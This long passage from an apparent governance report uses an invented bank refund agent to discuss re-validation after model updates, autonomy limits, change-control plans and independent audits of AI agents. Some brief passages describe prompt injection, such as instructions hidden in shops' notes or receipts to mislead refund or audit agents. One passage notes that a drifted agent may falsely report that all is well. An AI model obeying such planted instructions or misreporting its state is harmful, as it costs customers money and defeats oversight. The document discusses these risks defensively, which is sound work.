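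The bank closed the case on 8 April, six months after the clerk noticed the pattern. From December until then, an accurate status would have been "fix released, effect not confirmed".

### Which changes call for re-validation

*Generative AI on Wall Street* lists several changes that a firm may make to an approved agent. It may update the model or switch to another vendor's, change how several agents work together, or give the agent to more users than it planned. Developers should test any material change, and departments such as Risk and Compliance should approve it. Deciding which changes are material is hard. The firm could include any change that alters what the agent reads, remembers or can do, and then match the amount of testing to the change.

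| Change | Testing | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | All tests before the model handles live claims, then a staged release | The agent's owner, the risk team, staff who review claims |
| The bank changes a prompt or tool | All regression tests, fresh claims of the affected kind, then a staged release | The owner and the risk team |
| The agent gets a new power or a higher limit | A new approval, because the old one didn't cover it | Whoever gave the old approval |
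| New kinds of customers or claims | Tests on those claims | The owner, the risk team, staff who review claims |
| The agent's memory grows | The nightly test, and a way to restore an earlier memory | The owner |
| The bank changes the check or its rules | Replay of past blocked and escaped violations | Everyone who reads the figures |

The staff who review claims are the easiest to overlook. They have learned which mistakes the old model made, so after an update they may look for those and miss new ones.

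A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. The tutorial on industrial plants advises operators to lock the model to an exact version and log that version's identifier with every decision. This helps only if the identifier changes whenever the model does. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on agents in lending, proposes recording a code computed from the model's weights, which would reveal any change to them. But a bank can compute that code only if it has the weights, and the paper's simulation contained no model, so this part of the design is untested.

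A bank that rents its model from a provider can test its agent on the same 50 claims every night. If the agent usually gets about two wrong but one night gets eight wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many errors only about one night in a thousand. The bank can then hold payments and call the provider.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter. It proposes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a reference pattern from earlier runs. A new model can make that pattern meaningless, so the monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, appear to be working when it isn't. When the model changes, the paper would require an institution to suspend the agent immediately, discard the pattern and validate the agent again before reinstating it, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers.

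Suspending the refund agent would leave staff with several hundred extra claims a day. It would be cheaper for the bank to negotiate 60 days' notice of any update and access to the old model until it has tested the new one. It could then suspend the agent only when a change arrives unannounced. The bank should replace the monitor's reference pattern, as the paper proposes, but it must also keep the baseline measured at approval so that it can compare each new model with what it originally approved.

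### Checking that an agent is still fit for use

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) starts with a case from the legal department of a large aerospace company. Staff there had built an agent without engineers, and it had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how the company would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer.

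Their framework for continuous assurance has five parts, which could work as follows for the refund agent:

- **A dependency map** lists everything the agent needs, such as the model, the prompt, the card records, the data on shops' refunds and the staff who take the larger claims.
- **A readiness contract** sets minimum conditions that somebody can observe. For instance, data on shops' refunds arrives within a day, the model is the approved version, a set of sample claims gives the expected results, and the agent has a named owner who still works at the bank.
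- **Scheduled checks** test those conditions regularly and after any relevant change.
- **Diagnostics** sort each failure by type and estimate how much it matters.
- **Lifecycle governance** settles who owns the agent, who takes over a problem and when the bank retires the agent.

This would probably have helped with the duplicate refunds. Shops' refunds were taking up to five days to arrive, so a condition that they arrive within one day would have failed long before anyone noticed the pattern. It might not have led anyone to the other cause, the way the new model read shops' emails, unless the sample claims happened to include such an email.

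The evidence for the framework is thin. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor, a customised version of ChatGPT, and tested it on six scenarios. Its findings matched the expected ones in all six, and it correctly gave no verdict on two matters it could not verify. But the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings. They did not measure how many real failures the auditor would catch, how often it would raise false alarms, or how quickly an organisation would recover. They also acknowledge that the auditor runs on a model that can drift in the same ways as the agents it checks. The list of conditions is useful even without the auditor, since ordinary software can check most of them.

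An international meeting of researchers, AI developers and government bodies in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, two of which address changes to an agent. Validated deployment means setting criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, and making those criteria stricter as its autonomy and the sensitivity of its work increase. Runtime assurance means making sure the agent keeps its validated properties, including after it stores new information.

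Under the second principle, the bank should check a note like the one about the airline's passengers before the agent stores it long-term, and save earlier copies of the memory so that it can undo the note later. The monitoring must also be independent of the agent, because an agent that has drifted may report that all is well. The principles mainly collect what developers and governments already do or recommend, so an organisation still has to find out whether those practices work for its own agent.

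### Written rules for more or less autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies' advice to extend autonomy in stages leaves the thresholds to each organisation. A bank should write them down before it needs them, because a manager with a long queue of claims will always find a reason to raise the limit. The rules might look like this:

| Decision | Rule (invented) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit from €200 to €300 | Two quarters in a row below 0.30 wrong payments per 1,000 claims; no serious weakness overdue; at most two wrong proposals in 1,000 trial claims of €200 to €300 | A risk manager who does not run the agent |
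| Cut the limit to €50 at once | One payment to a stranger's card; 110 attempted violations in a month, against the usual 80; a model change nobody approved; or a failure of the check or its log | Software, or anyone on duty in the payments team |
| Restore the limit | The bank knows the cause, has tested a fix, and has completed a month of staged release without an alarm | The same risk manager |

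The trial claims are necessary because a good record on small refunds is poor evidence about larger ones. During the trial, the agent proposes a decision on each larger claim, but staff make the final decision. Even if the agent made no mistakes on 1,000 trial claims, its true error rate could still be 3 per 1,000, so the first increase should be small.

The person who lowers the limit shouldn't need permission, because delaying a necessary cut can lose customers money, while reversing a mistaken one takes some staff time. Attempts would almost never rise from 80 to 110 by chance alone. A single payment to a stranger's card may well be bad luck, but the bank can find that out after lowering the limit.

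A rule that also required the agent to keep the same model for two quarters would be safer, but if the provider updates the model every few months, the agent would never move past €200. The bank could count the old model's record if the new one does at least as well on the same difficult claims.

### Approving future changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same problem for longer. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) says approval "was designed for a frozen artifact", while some AI systems keep changing. The main American response is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

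Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer lists the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version, the FDA asked for a limited number of specific changes, each with a test and a pass mark fixed in advance. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer should tell users what has changed. Test data must be separate from the data used to train or tune the model, and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can ask a court to seize.

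An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows a plan in use. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original device's accuracy targets on data from patients it had never encountered. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Keeping the original targets limits how far accuracy can fall over several updates. If a bank compared each new model only with the last and tolerated up to 10% more errors each time, five updates could leave the agent with about 60% more errors (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), even though each one passed.

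A plan for the refund agent might cover three changes.

| Planned change | Pass mark fixed in advance (invented) | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's next version of the same model | No more errors than the approved version on 1,000 difficult claims that are new to both | Another provider's model |
| New instructions for reading shops' emails | At most 5 wrong payments and 5 wrong refusals on 200 fresh claims | Instructions that change who may receive money |
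| A new source of data on shops' refunds | At most one refund in 1,000 missing over a month | Data that lets the agent alter customers' records |

The bank can readily apply the same discipline. It decides what counts as success before it sees the results, compares each version with the one it approved, and requires new approval for anything outside the plan.

Other parts transfer badly. The maker of a medical device usually controls the model it retrains, but the bank rents a model that its provider changes for thousands of customers at once. "The next version of the same model" is also much vaguer than the specific changes the FDA wants, because a new general-purpose model may behave differently in ways nobody listed. Fraudsters will look for those differences, a threat that software reading lung scans doesn't face. And a bank doesn't break the law merely by ignoring its internal plan,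 so someone independent of the agent's owner has to enforce it.

Few manufacturers use the plans, even in medicine. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers could not say why. One reason may be that a plan can cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses this limit in connection with a European proposal to adopt similar plans. The plans also have little history with systems that adapt by themselves. In late 2024, an FDA official told Healthcare Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

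The EU AI Act similarly exempts changes planned in the first conformity assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* says that US bank supervisors have no template for controlling changes to agents. For now, a bank that wants such a plan will have to design most of it itself.

### How corrections go wrong

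Adding another block after every failure is a tempting mistake, because blocks also stop honest claims. If each new rule wrongly stops 0.3% of honest claims, and the rules err independently, twenty rules will stop nearly 6%, or about 1,200 honest claims a month. Staff must then review these claims, which worsens approval fatigue. The bank can recognise this pattern when attempts per 1,000 claims stay level while the list of rules grows.

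A second problem arises when people adjust the agent until it passes the tests. A developer who edits the prompt after every failed claim may end up with 98 correct out of 100, partly because some of the instructions fit only those claims. The bank can check for this by testing the agent on the claims it locked away. If the agent gets 84 out of 100 of those right, 84 is the better estimate. Once anyone has used the locked claims to adjust the agent, they become part of the regression test and the bank needs new ones.

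Repairs can also cause new failures. The changed prompt, for example, made the agent refuse customers who were owed money. The new data on shops' refunds may include notes written by shops, and a dishonest shop could hide instructions for the agent in them. After each repair, the bank should therefore check what the agent can now read that it couldn't before.

Finally, organisations close cases without finding out whether the fix worked. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put principles for responsible AI into practice. It found many tools that detect problems, record evidence or control releases, but few systems that connect these tools with the people responsible so that a warning leads to a verified correction. Few of the studies followed a tool through long use in a real organisation.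 The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies qualified, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set, but the gap is plausible.

For each case, the bank should record how often the failure happened before and after the fix, and in how many claims. A count such as "eleven of twelve cases closed" shows directors only how much work the staff did. Sometimes the numbers will be too small to help. If a failure happened once last quarter and not at all this quarter, chance could easily explain the difference. The bank should then record that the fix passed its tests but that live claims can't yet show whether it worked.

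## Having a claim of improvement checked independently

The larger bank's own staff decided what counted as an incident, recorded the incidents, and calculated that the refund agent's incident rate had fallen from 0.60 per 1,000 claims in quarter 1 to 0.20 in quarter 3. (The bank's figures are still invented.) The staff had a stake in the result, so a director or regulator might reasonably want someone else to check it. Outsiders can do this, but the audits that companies usually buy check other things.

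### Design, operation and results

An auditor might confirm that the bank's controls were well designed on a certain date, that they worked throughout a period, or that the agent's results improved between two periods. A SOC 2 report, which business customers often ask suppliers for, covers the controls' design and operation but not whether results improved. The AICPA, the main American professional body for accountants, sets the rules for these reports.

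In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether controls were suitably designed as of a single date. For the refund agent, the auditor might read the rule that sends refunds above €200 to staff and confirm that it would work if the software applied it. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditor might choose 40 large refunds from across the year and check that staff approved each one.

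If the rule failed for 2% of large refunds, the auditor's sample of 40 would have a 45% chance of containing no failure (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). More importantly, the rule could work every time while the agent made three times as many wrong payments below €200. A second certificate may not help. Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination* describes a software company that has both a Type 2 report and certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Neither requires anyone to show that an agent fails less often than it did.

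No widely accepted standard appears to exist for independently checking a claim that an agent has become safer. Accountants have general rules for checking claims outside the financial accounts, and they already use them for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. But those rules require suitable criteria to check the claim against. Companies and auditors largely agree on what to count when measuring emissions, while each organisation still writes its own definition of an agent incident.

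AIUC-1, a standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to an independent check of improvement because it requires repeated tests of the agent itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. Schellman, the audit firm she runs, explains that AIUC subjects an agent to thousands of adversarial scenarios and repeats the tests quarterly "to ensure ongoing compliance". Because the tests check compliance, an agent could pass every quarter while its results slowly worsen. Sensiba, another audit firm, says AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, which may make the results hard to compare.

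### Checking the bank's claim

A reviewer should first ask for the exact wording of the bank's claim and the definitions the bank fixed before quarter 2. The reviewer also needs proof of when the bank fixed them, such as a copy it sent to its auditors at the time. If staff chose the measure after seeing the results, the reviewer should treat the improvement as something to test in the next quarter.

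Next, the reviewer should recalculate the rates from raw logs instead of the bank's spreadsheet. A log can be incomplete, so the reviewer should also compare it with records from a system the agent's team doesn't control. Suppose the log contains 45,000 refunds for quarter 3, but the payment system shows 45,210 in the agent's name. The 210 extra refunds may have bypassed the pre-action check, and any incidents among them are missing from the bank's count.

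The reviewer then looks for changes in what staff counted. Perhaps in July they stopped recording wrong payments that customers returned within a week, and there were nine of these in quarter 3. Under the old definition, the agent had 21 incidents instead of 12, and its rate was 0.35 per 1,000 claims. A manager may have made the change without meaning to mislead anyone, thinking that a payment the customer had returned wasn't worth a form.

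### Looking for incidents that nobody recorded

Recalculating the rate only checks the incidents that staff wrote down. To find others, the reviewer has to read claims.

Suppose the reviewer reads a random sample of 2,000 of the 60,000 claims from quarter 3, which takes about 167 hours at five minutes a claim, and finds two wrong payments that nobody recorded. The sample is one-thirtieth of the total, so the best estimate is 2 × 30 = 60 unrecorded incidents, five times as many as the bank reported.

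Two is a very small number to base an estimate on. If *m* is the number of unrecorded incidents that a sample of this size would contain on average, the ends of the 95% interval are the values that satisfy

1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.025, which gives *m* ≈ 0.24

e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.025, which gives *m* ≈ 7.22

The reviewer would find two or more unrecorded incidents only 2.5% of the time at the lower value, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time at the upper value. Multiplying both values by 30 gives a range of roughly 7 to 217 unrecorded incidents.

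Including the 12 that staff recorded, the agent's true rate was between about 0.3 and 3.8 per 1,000 claims, with a best estimate of 1.2, whereas the bank had claimed 0.20. The reviewer can't accept the improvement yet, but hasn't disproved it either, because staff may have missed incidents in quarter 1 too. If they recorded one in six in both quarters, the rate did fall by two-thirds, but it was always six times what the bank believed. If they recorded everything in quarter 1 and only one in six in quarter 3, the rate doubled. The reviewer needs to read a sample from quarter 1 as well.

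The reviewer should also find out why staff missed the two payments. If a clerk quietly corrected both under a procedure that began in July, quarter 3's records are probably less complete than quarter 1's.

A larger sample would narrow the range, but slowly. To get it to between about 60% and 160% of the estimate, the reviewer would have to find around 16 unrecorded incidents, which would probably mean reading 16,000 claims.

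Comparing the bank's records with complaints is a cheaper check. Suppose 20 payments in quarter 3 turned out to be wrong after shops or customers complained, and the bank had recorded only five of them. If staff are equally likely to record incidents with and without complaints, the 12 incidents they recorded are about a quarter of all incidents, and the true total is around 12 × 20/5 = 48. In practice a complaint makes staff more likely to record the incident, so 48 is probably too low.

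At this stage the reviewer could confirm that *recorded* incidents fell from 0.60 to 0.20 per 1,000 claims, but the bank shouldn't shorten that to "incidents fell".

### New tests and old fixes

The reviewer should also compare the old and new versions of the agent on difficult claims that the bank's staff have never seen. If errors fell from 80 to 50 on the bank's own 1,000 test claims but only from 78 to 74 on the reviewer's, the staff have probably fitted the agent to their test. The reviewer can tell the staff what kinds of mistakes the agent made without handing over the claims.

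Finally, the reviewer picks several fixes and traces each to its effect. The bank shouldn't choose them. If three of twelve closed cases involved fixes that didn't work, a random sample of four would include at least one of those three about 75% of the time.

The reviewer might, for example, check the duplicate refunds that followed emails from shops. The bank says attempts fell from 60 in a quarter to nine. The reviewer would confirm both numbers in the log of the pre-action check, then count how many customers attached such an email. If that count fell from about 600 a month before the fix to only 100 a month afterwards, an unchanged agent would have attempted about ten duplicates that quarter, so the fix would explain almost none of the drop.

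### Illinois requires audits of the largest developers

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent audit requirement.

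The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. These developers have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bank is not one of them, though its provider might be. Even then, the audits will not cover card refunds, because the Act concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

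The audit tests compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, which requires a developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, a term missing from the Act's list of definitions. The auditor may also recommend how the developer can "improve its policies and processes", so here too "improve" applies to the organisation and not its AI. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor would look at how the framework handles incidents but doesn't clearly have to check whether the developer reported them all.

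The audit might cover a claim of improvement, because the audited section also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. If a developer announced that its new model was much less likely to help someone build a biological weapon, the auditor would arguably have to consider whether that was true. But the ban doesn't apply to a reasonable statement made in good faith, and a developer that says nothing about improvement doesn't have to prove any.

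Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the prospect of a published audit report may influence developers more than the fine does.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as one page long. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the agreement adds no regulatory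 requirements.

The external auditor will assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is similar to what a Type 2 report assesses, except that each company largely decides how its controls are intended to operate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both receive favourable reports after very different tests.

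Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees should also meet by the end of January. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. This could be useful if it lets them influence the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether a company meets it.

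### Bills, pledges and proposals

California legislators introduced two bills on independent checks of AI in 2025. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications that met the organisations' standards. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection if they were sued over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have required anyone to have an audit. Both bills could still be amended in 2026, so a company would need to check their final text and whether either became law.

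In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator who is there every week could notice a trend that an annual visitor would miss, such as the rise in forbidden probing that OpenAI found only after the attack on Hugging Face. Whether the evaluators test for improvement depends on what they may see, measure and publish. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they work alongside.

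OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it makes fewer than 0.5 wrong payments per 1,000 claims. That would depend on smaller claims, for instance that the check stops 95% of attempted violations and that staff record nearly every incident. The two unrecorded payments the reviewer found would undermine the claim about recording, and anyone reading the safety case could see which conclusion depended on it.

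A safety case is normally an argument that a system meets a fixed level of safety, although a developer could write one to argue that a system has become safer. A safety case goes out of date when the system changes. Mirto and colleagues found that research on agents and regulation relies heavily on assurance cases, their term for the broader method, and they argue that evidence about agents needs to be updated after deployment.

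| Arrangement | Status | Who it reaches | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Binding; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Conformity with the Act and the developer's own framework |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | Bill; certification voluntary | Developers of AI models and applications | Conformity with a certifier's standards |
| AB 1405 (2025 text) | Bill | AI auditors | Neither; it regulates auditors |
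| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies that signed | Conformity: whether controls work as intended |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on their access and task |
| Safety cases | Proposal | Frontier developers | Usually a fixed level of safety |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Commercial | Any company that buys it | Conformity, with quarterly tests of the agent |

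None of these would require the bank, an ordinary deployer, to have its refund agent audited. The bank might ask its provider for an AIUC-1 certificate, but it would need to check whether the certified agent had the same tools, prompt and limits as its own.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Under the Illinois Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have relevant expertise and disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years. An auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

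Desai worries most that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence means. She gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews, or that agreed to leave major risks out of its review. Customers could mistake that firm's narrow findings for approval of the whole system. Desai's own firm sells accredited assessments, so it would benefit from stricter qualifications for auditors, but the gap she describes is real. She also warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers.

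The market for certifying agents is small, and its participants have several roles. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and offers insurance for agents. The insurance may encourage honest testing, because an insurer loses money when the agents it covers fail, but AIUC also gains from issuing more certificates. KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm, has had its own agentic system certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, which Sensiba says helped develop AIUC-1, lets companies display the certification in its public registry. Because of these overlaps, a buyer should ask who benefits from a favourable result, although they aren't evidence of misconduct and a new field needs its few experts to help write standards.

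The bank can reduce the problem by having its audit committee, instead of the agent's manager, appoint the reviewer. A fixed three-year term would make the reviewer less anxious about next year's contract. The reviewer should also choose which claims to read and be able to report to the committee without the manager's approval.

### What the reviewer may see and publish

An auditor needs the original records to recalculate a rate. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict what they copy, keep or write down. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it hard for an auditor to rerun an analysis or defend a disputed finding months later.

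The bank's main concern is customers' privacy. It could have the reviewer work on the bank's computers and replace each customer's name with a code. The code must stay the same across claims, or the reviewer can't see that one person submitted five claims for €180. The bank's contract with the provider also needs to give the reviewer access to the provider's records, since the bank can't hand over logs that only the provider holds.

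A standard format would reduce the work of independent checking. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that export test results and records of decisions in a form that software can read and link to particular legal requirements. Illinois will require large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily.

The public will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact, within the reasons the Act allows, and must normally describe and justify its redactions. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, are only guaranteed a redacted copy. The bank could let readers work out the uncertainty in its result, without revealing anything sensitive, by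 publishing four numbers: 60,000 claims, 12 recorded incidents, 2,000 claims read, and two more incidents found.

### Using agents to audit agents

An AI agent could read all 60,000 claims, which no reviewer has time to do. Audit firms have begun to use agents in their own work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes one company's audit agents, which undergo the same quarterly tests as other agents certified under AIUC-1. Those tests provide some evidence that an audit agent resists manipulation, but they don't measure how many unrecorded refunds it would miss.

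Human sampling can help answer that question. Suppose an audit agent flags 600 of the bank's claims as suspicious. People read all 600 and find 50 unrecorded incidents. They then read a random 2,000 of the 59,400 claims that the agent didn't flag, and find nothing wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, there could be up to about 89 incidents among the unflagged claims (3/2,000 × 59,400). The reviewer can therefore say that the bank failed to record between 50 and about 139 incidents. This range is much narrower than 7 to 217 and takes only 50 more hours of reading. Without the random sample, the reviewer would have no upper limit.

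The two agents may also make the same mistakes. If both use the model that took a shop's refund notice as proof that the bank owed the customer money, the audit agent will probably approve refunds it should flag. Using a different model for the audit agent reduces this risk, although models from different companies can share weaknesses. The audit agent also reads the same receipts as the refund agent, so a fraudster can hide an instruction to the audit agent in a receipt. The reviewer should plant some errors and hidden instructions among the claims to see whether the audit agent catches them.

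Somebody has to answer for an audit's conclusion, no matter how much of the reading an agent does. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results.
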